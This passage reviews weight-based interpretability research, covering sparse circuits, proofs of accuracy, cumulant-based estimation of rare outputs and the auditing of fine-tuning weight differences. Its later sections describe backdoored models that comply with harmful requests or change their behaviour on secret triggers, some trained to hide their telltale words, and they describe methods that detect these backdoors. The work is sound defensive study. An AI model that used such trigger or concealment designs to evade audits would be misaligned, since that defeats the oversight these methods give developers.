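The graph contains 150 pieces, which the researchers chose by testing the prediction under random and adversarial removal. Without those tests, they got a graph of six pieces, almost all from the two main paths. These six gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than in the full model. But an adversary that could restore any of the other pieces pushed the probability below 0.05%, compared with 44.3% for the larger graph. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

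Even the larger graph is an incomplete explanation. Its links measure the effect of small changes on one prompt, and the actual calculation is nonlinear, so nobody could work out the model's output from the graph alone.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has a clear role, changing its write direction should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with a multiple of the unembedding row for "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Because the piece is mostly inactive on other colons, this edit should disrupt ordinary text less than a rule that always puts "o" after a colon.

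The edit worked but had some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a model's weights. With 947 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit for the same probability of "o". With only ten examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on text near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers chose this behaviour because the model has a few specialised pieces for it, so the result doesn't show how often such edits would succeed.

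### Training a model to have readable weights

VPD tries to interpret an ordinary model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models whose weights are easier to interpret. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In a note on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes training with sparse weights as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are few and there are no interference weights.

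The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other unit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same loss on general code.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

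1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as a value and copies it to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

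A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them give an average of 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.05 after 40. In a long nested list, the average should therefore fall below the threshold, and the model should close the list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues ran the model on long lists, and it made this mistake. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

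Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also raises its loss. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect this kind of training to produce a frontier model. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type changed the dense model's prediction too, but these results are preliminary.

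A small, readable circuit can also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and usually found smaller circuits in the sparse ones. Drori then searched for a circuit to do a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, and found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The genuine task of choosing "he" or "she" took only about ten nodes, but a faithful method should arguably have found no circuit for the nonsensical task.

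In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, apparently because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on these same-gender sentences. Drori had switched off the units outside each circuit, and suspects that holding them at their average values would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The six-piece graph for "her" has a similar problem, and it also came from a search without adversarial tests.

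### How a single weight passes a test

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can describe when one weight matters across all of a model's usual text, not just in one task. In July 2026 they tested samples of nonzero MLP weights from two sparse and two dense models. For each weight, the procedure was as follows:

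1. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and collected the positions where its predictions changed most.
2. A language model read these passages and proposed up to 100 rules, each in the form of a short computer program that returns true or false for every position.
3. They restored the weight only where a rule was true, then only where it was false, and measured the model's loss each time.
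4. They tested the best rule again on new text.

A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule is true undoes at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only where the rule is false undoes at most 25%. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If the increase is only 0.00005 with the weight restored where the rule is true, that undoes 87.5% of the damage. If the increase is 0.00036 with the weight restored everywhere else, that undoes 10%, so the rule meets both thresholds. The rule must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that is always true would otherwise pass for every weight. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule that the current token is "import" or "from" passed.

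The stricter "reliable" rate counts only weights whose average score over ten more samples of text was clearly high enough.

| Model | Type | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

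Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Changing the language model that writes the rules can also shift the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stays the same. Most of the rules only check for certain tokens or their immediate neighbours. A weight with a more abstract role would fail the test even if it had a clear explanation, so the true rates could be higher. A rule that passes predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases.

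### What remains uncertain for unusual inputs

All of these methods describe weights, but they learn or check the descriptions by running a model on text. VPD trained its pieces and importance estimates on the Pile. Gao and colleagues could read connections directly from the weights, but they used task prompts to find which mattered. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote and tested their rules on text similar to each model's training data, and left open whether the rules would hold for other kinds of text.

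In VPD, the pieces and the remainder always add up to the original matrices, but the estimates of which pieces matter are not guaranteed to be right for every input. If the trigger for some behaviour never appears in the training text, removing the weights behind that behaviour does not increase the training loss. Those weights could end up in the remainder, or in a piece whose label describes something else. The adversary does little to prevent this, because it searches for harmful removals only on ordinary text. The second network's estimates of which pieces matter could also be wrong on inputs unlike those it trained on.

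The bracket-counting circuit is more encouraging. Gao and colleagues understood how it calculates its answer, and they used this to predict mistakes on inputs that the task did not include. A list of passages on which a weight matters doesn't allow this kind of prediction for passages unlike those on the list.

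## Predicting average behaviour without sampling inputs

Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on a random sample of inputs. The result depends on the sample and provides little information about behaviour too rare to appear in it. Two lines of research instead use the weights to calculate average behaviour over all inputs of a given kind. One proves a minimum accuracy for a particular network, and the other estimates a network's mean output without running it on any input. So far, both work only for small or very simple networks.

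### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. There are 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, so the researchers could prove each model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%. But each additional number in the input would make this proof at least 64 times as long.

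Shorter proofs use an understanding of how the weights solve the task. Multiplying out the query-key matrices gives a table of attention scores over tokens, in which larger numbers score higher. The score rises by about 1.236 each time the number increases by 1, so 41 gets about e^1.236, or 3.4, times as much attention as 40. The output-value matrices copy whichever number the head attends to, except for some of the smallest numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter. For the input 5, 40, 10, 41, the head gives 41 just over three quarters of its attention, and 41 gets the highest logit.

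The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that a model must answer an input correctly if it answers certain simpler inputs correctly. These simpler inputs contain only the original input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers, so the number of cases to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The calculation takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

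Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by replacing parts of the model with simpler approximations and assuming the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. The researchers constructed 100 of these strategies, bringing the total to 102. The table shows five of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
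|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

A model's true accuracy cannot be lower than its guarantee, but it can be much higher. With a guarantee of 95.3%, a model could fail on up to about 790,000 inputs, but the models actually failed on about 13,000 on average.

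More careful reasoning can recover some of the lost accuracy without extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The first term is 10 for small numbers and 0 for large ones, and the second is 0 for small numbers and 10 for large ones. The sum is always 10, but a proof that finds the minimum of each term separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the shared part of one term into the other before taking the minimums, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

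The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted each model. Some proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that followed this pattern more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation across all inputs instead of a sample.

### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

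In these models, the pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next-strongest pattern in the table of attention scores, so that pattern alone closely approximates the whole table. However, the table is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the slow steps that a shorter proof has to avoid. The proof would instead have to simplify each matrix separately and then bound the error in their product.

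Gross and colleagues tried this, but their guarantee was useless because its limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They had no explanation of how the leftover parts of the four matrices interact, so their proof had to assume that the errors reinforce one another as much as possible. Similarly, if four numbers are each up to 10% too large, their product can be up to 46% too large, because 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. Errors can compound further in a deeper network, which has many more multiplications. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel out in practice, and they suggest that future methods estimate what typically happens instead of the worst case.

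Later proofs covered networks with MLPs, but still on artificial tasks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Its proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) found a short way to bound the error of a ReLU MLP that helps to perform modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve, so the known error bounds for that approximation also apply to the MLP.

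### The mean output of a few neurons

An estimate does not need to allow for the worst case. Consider a ReLU neuron with weights 3 and 4, whose two inputs are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ReLU replaces the negative half of this distribution with zero, which leaves a mean output of

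5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Formulas can predict a model's average behaviour without sampling inputs. Random sampling would take about 85,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01. Frey and Hinton published formulas of this kind in 1999.

The next layer is harder to predict because its inputs are not Gaussian. Suppose a second neuron has weights 4 and −3, so its output is independent of the first neuron's. A third neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the first two. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 4.13. If it were Gaussian, the third neuron's mean output would be 4.13/√(2π), or 1.65. The true value is 1.41, because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time and has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

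Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance if two variables are involved. The third and fourth measure asymmetry and the weight of the tails. All cumulants from the third onwards are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. In this example the third is zero, and taking the fourth into account changes the estimate to

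(4.13 / √(2π)) × (1 − 1.20/24) ≈ 1.56

where 1.20 is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance. This removes about a third of the error.

The errors are much smaller in wide layers, because a sum of many roughly independent terms is close to Gaussian. If the third neuron added the outputs of 128 independent neurons like the first two and subtracted those of another 128, the plain Gaussian formula's estimate would be only about 0.04% too high.

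### Cumulant propagation

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this idea to whole networks. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their internals. Their networks are MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs, and every layer has the same width n. The method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

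1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. Every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, it calculates the new cumulants exactly. For example, a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the new cumulants with a series and keeps only those up to a chosen order K.
4. After the last layer, it returns the first cumulant of each output, which is the estimated mean.

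The calculation uses the weights and the description of the input distribution, but never runs the network on an input.

A naive version of step 3 goes wrong when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant, as it does in a variance. Take two Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of their ReLU outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

Different neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have correlations of around 1/16, so the first two terms are almost exact and become more accurate as the width grows. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so these terms underestimate its variance by about 3% at any width. Wu and colleagues treat repeated neurons separately to avoid this. When they removed that step and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

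With these corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. A higher K gives a more accurate estimate in a wide enough network but requires larger tables. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 16.8 million entries. The fastest version stores the largest tables in compressed form, which cuts the running time by a factor of about n.

To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations, because a layer has n² weights. The two methods compare as follows, for a fixed number of layers:

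| Method | Running time grows like |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Fastest cumulant propagation | n/ε² |

For n = 256 and ε² = 1/65,536, these expressions equal about 4.3 billion and 16.8 million. The actual operation counts also include constant factors, which are larger for cumulant propagation and grow with depth. Wu and colleagues proved the result only for polynomial activation functions and small required errors (ε² at most about 1/n²). ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

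### Tests against sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true means. With four hidden layers, the fastest versions were typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, measured by the error for a given number of operations. With two layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a deeper network would need to be wider to keep the error the same.

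These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised the code for real hardware.

The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Sampling could run the network 5,695 times with the same number of operations as cumulant propagation. If the probability is about 1.8 in a million, that many runs produce no examples about 99% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% at such probabilities, and it beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities almost 100 times lower.

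For trained transformers, methods that run the model have done better. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tests ways to estimate how often a small transformer would rank a particular unlikely token first. The best methods used importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that choice. Methods that extrapolated from activations recorded on ordinary inputs did less well but still beat plain sampling. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights, as Hilton explained in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

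### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the activations are nearly Gaussian and the low-order cumulants capture most of their deviation from a Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and that a network has learned to compute x₃ = x₁x₂. All the means and covariances are zero, as they would be for three independent coin flips. The product x₁x₂x₃ is always 1, but a method that tracks only means and covariances would estimate its average as 0. The difference appears only in the third-order cumulant, or only in the eleventh-order cumulant if the network learned the product of ten coin flips.

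Tracking every high-order cumulant would take far too long, so the estimator would need information about which ones matter. The Alignment Research Center plans to collect this information during training and update it after each step. In November 2025, its *Competing with sampling* reported partial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

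The input distribution is another obstacle. A formula describes Gaussian inputs completely, but for the prompts people send to a chatbot, there is only a large collection of examples.

ARC is interested in trained networks because of rare but dangerous behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the goal as estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the weights and then training the model to reduce it. Ordinary training can't reduce that probability if the failure never occurs in the training data. Wu and colleagues have trained a network using an estimate computed from weights, but only to make a small MLP imitate a random one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation.

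### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to find better ways of estimating the mean outputs of random ReLU networks. Entrants can use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The organisers said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to sample at all.

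In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of width 256, making them much deeper than those in which cumulant propagation had beaten sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One team wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it had put most of its effort into an analytic method, which it thought was winning because it had misread a table. When the team tested plain sampling with the official scorer, sampling did 4.4 times better.

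The strongest published entries both used the weights and ran the network. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model. Many entries replaced random inputs with a carefully spaced set of input directions (quasi-Monte Carlo). In one comparison, the error with random inputs was 2.36 times as large as with a well-chosen set. Entrants also saved computation by skipping neurons that were always off and simplifying the calculation for those that were always on.

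Team Puffi combined sampling with analytic estimation. It ran the network on 66,048 inputs (33,024 pairs of opposites) and compared the average activations at the ninth layer with an analytic estimate. It used the difference to correct the final result, which reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%.

The same team made the clearest advance in methods that never run the network. Its new estimator compresses the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers at each layer. On 30 test networks, the estimator's error was 48% lower than ARC's method with K = 4, and it used roughly 1/200 of the compute. But its error was about eight times that of the best quasi-Monte Carlo method.

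For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to help cumulant methods. One entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took a weighted average of an analytic estimate based on covariances (75%) and a sampling estimate (25%). If the two methods make different errors, averaging partly cancels them.

In the contest, existing analytic methods did not beat sampling on deep networks, even with full access to the weights and even when the weights and inputs both followed simple formulas. Entrants may find better analytic methods, so this result doesn't show that sampling will always win on such networks.

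### Limits for arbitrary networks

Some questions about networks are hard for any method, such as whether any input produces a given output. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a ReLU network can calculate "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1), "a or b" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and "not a" as 1 − a. It can therefore represent any logical formula, and asking whether it ever outputs 1 is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time.

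The question is even harder for transformers, which accept inputs of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that it is undecidable for a common idealised type of transformer with unlimited precision, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such transformer. With fixed precision, an algorithm exists, but in some settings the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

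Average outputs are easier to approximate than to calculate exactly. If a network represents a logical formula, its average output is the share of inputs that make the formula true. Sampling can estimate that share to within one percentage point with roughly 10,000 runs, however complicated the formula is. But it cannot distinguish a share of zero from a share of one in a trillion.

These results concern the hardest possible networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately hidden behaviours also cannot be found efficiently, even with full access to the weights.

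### The matching sampling principle

Someone who knows how a network came to have its weights may be able to explain behaviour that is hard to find from the weights alone. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling when given a suitable explanation of the weights. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For any ε, the estimator must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples.

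The principle as first stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network an additional random input, called the context, and asks the estimator for the network's average output in that context. The estimator has to be accurate on average over all contexts, and there are far too many for the explanation to list an answer for each.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network that can output only 0 or 1 outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. If the explanation gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input, a mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 inputs it has checked, so for n-bit inputs it returns 100/2ⁿ. If the network does always output 1, the principle implies that there is a short explanation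 of why.

An explanation can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about three million.

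The evidence for the principle comes from problems without trained weights. Besides random MLPs, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers three other kinds of random problem, including estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. No explanation is needed in these cases because the weights or formulas have no learned structure.

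A stronger conjecture is very likely false. With t samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/t, so the sum of these errors over t = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding total finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related version. They checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean.

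Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle. It does not refute the principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. The counterexample matters more for their methods, because they had hoped to replace the vague term "mechanistic" with a precise condition that AI systems could work with. Beating sampling would not have fully defined "mechanistic" anyway, since quasi-Monte Carlo methods often beat sampling by running the network on well-chosen inputs.

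### The no-coincidence conjecture

The matching sampling principle assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. Eric Neyman of ARC turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which map different 3n-bit inputs to different 3n-bit outputs, and the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

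A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,000, and the probability of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ if the outputs behave like independent random strings. A circuit that has the property therefore probably has some structure that causes it.

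The conjecture states that a fast algorithm can check explanations of this structure. The algorithm must accept at least one reasonably short explanation for each circuit with the property, and it must reject every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the algorithm may also accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture leaves open how to find an explanation, which could be much harder than checking one.

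Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks in *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025). It needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that a striking pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. They showed that wide random networks have this property if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition, and ReLU meets it only after its average of 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output.

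## What changes in weights reveal about fine-tuning

Analysts can study what fine-tuning changed in a model, which is a narrower task than estimating a large model's behaviour from its weights. Developers often publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, but not the fine-tuning data. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the exact change in each weight, which the analyst still has to interpret.

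### Why a difference can be easier to read

For one weight matrix and an incoming vector a, the change in output is

W_post a − W_base a = ΔW a, where ΔW = W_post − W_base

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights cancels out whatever fine-tuning left unchanged, so an analyst does not have to explain how the model handles grammar or geography. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 7 in one model normally corresponds to neuron 7 in the other. This is not true of two models trained separately.

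The change can also have a simple form. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, consider a matrix that receives the same input a at every training step. Each step of gradient descent subtracts η g aᵀ, where η is the step size and g the error signal, so after T steps

ΔW = −η (g₁ + … + g_T) aᵀ

This matrix has rank one no matter how long training lasts. Real fine-tuning adds up the changes from many inputs, but examples that teach the same behaviour may push the weights in similar directions. LoRA, the low-rank fine-tuning method described earlier, limits the rank of the change by design.

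### What a singular value decomposition extracts

Suppose a base matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the fine-tuned matrix has rows (4.4, 4.6) and (3.7, 5.3). Their difference has rows (3.4, 2.6) and (3.7, 4.3), and none of the four entries stands out. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the difference into rank-one pieces:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

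| Piece | Input direction v | Output direction u | Strength σ | Rows of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.6, 0.8) | 7.07 | (3, 3) and (4, 4) |
| 2 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.71 | (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.3) |

For the input (1, 1), fine-tuning adds (6, 8) to the output, a vector of length 10. For the equally long input (1, −1), it adds (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The part of the weight change that acts on the first input accounts for 99% of the sum of the change's squared entries, so an analyst could ignore the other part and lose little.

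### Monitoring a model along its strongest changes

WeightWatch, a method Zhong and Raghunathan introduced in August 2025, has one step that reads weights and another that runs the model. Each layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one in the attention part and one in the MLP. The first step applies an SVD to the change in each matrix and keeps the 20 strongest output directions, or 40 per layer, without labelling them.

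In the second step, WeightWatch runs the model on ordinary conversations and measures the cosine similarity between every token's activation and every direction. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction, and flags a later input if any of its tokens has a value outside that range. If n inputs come from the same distribution, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum and a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs.

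The main tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models and took the others from earlier work.

| Training method | Models | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Five, each with a different type of trigger | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.20% to 0.42% |
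| Full fine-tuning | 15 for each of three types of trigger | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback | Five | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

The model with the 67% rate responded to any of three trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to how often those two words appeared in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. They got a much better result with other words.

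Methods that look for patterns in activations usually need examples of the trigger. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. A single direction from the weight change separated the two groups cleanly. BEAT, which uses only a model's outputs, caught 0.3% to 32% of triggered prompts in the five models at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

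WeightWatch also flagged questions about topics that developers had tried to make models forget. It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in one model and 95% about harmful content in another, but only 36% about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. Changing the third model's activations along the directions restored 77% of its original performance on the biology questions and 39% on the cybersecurity questions. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that most unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it.

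### What the directions showed in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million conversations and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. They used GPT-5.1 to write a short label based on ten conversations from each end. The labels included step-by-step mathematics, refusals and, in all three models, prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

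Labels for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This supports the finding about Qwen, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer directions with emoji labels. The test also did not compare the chat models with their base models, so some of the preference may predate fine-tuning.

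OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the labels could also be checked against it. About 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney, and three directions had labels about it. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples, but no label mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including a topic in the data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour.

An audit of this kind can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor will not appear in the labels, even if its direction is among the strongest. Live monitoring is less restricted because it can raise an alarm the first time a user types the trigger.

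### Turning directions into words

Researchers can also label a direction without using any conversations. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin used the J++ lens described earlier to translate the strongest output directions into lists of tokens. They used the base model's lens, so the method doesn't require running the suspect model.

The researchers tested the method on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One model mentioned whales when it saw a trigger, another mentioned them whenever the prompt concerned classical music, and a third criticised Elon Musk when asked about him. Each backdoor also had a variant trained to keep the telltale words unlikely on ordinary prompts. In 11 of 12 models, the method's top ten tokens included a word that named the hidden behaviour. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor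 would have to recognise them in the list.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. Whale words did not rank high in the controls, so their high rank in the backdoored models reflected the hidden behaviour. The result was less clear for a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests when triggered. Words associated with refusal ranked just as high in its control, because both models had been trained on refusals. The list showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

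The input directions of the matrices that read from the residual stream can point to the trigger. For the classical-music, Musk and harmful-compliance backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary. These words also ranked high in the controls, which had learned to read the same words without learning a backdoor. So an auditor has to put a candidate word in a prompt and run the model to find out whether it is a trigger.

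### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to describe weight differences in plain language. Their task, WeightDiffQA, is to answer a question about how a base model and its fine-tuned version differ, given both models. Researchers can create test cases by choosing the answer first and then training a model to match it.

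Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), was published in October 2025 and works as follows for hidden topics:

1. For each of 4,760 topics, they fine-tuned a copy of the base model to bring up the topic only after a trigger. One copy mentioned the NBA if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by more digits.
2. They attached the same new LoRA adapter to 4,660 of these copies in turn and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" Training adjusted the adapter to make the correct answer more probable.
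3. They attached the finished adapter to the remaining 100 copies and asked the same question.

If θ stands for the base weights, τ_i for the change in copy i and α for the adapter, training minimises the average of

−ln P(y_i | q; θ + τ_i + α)

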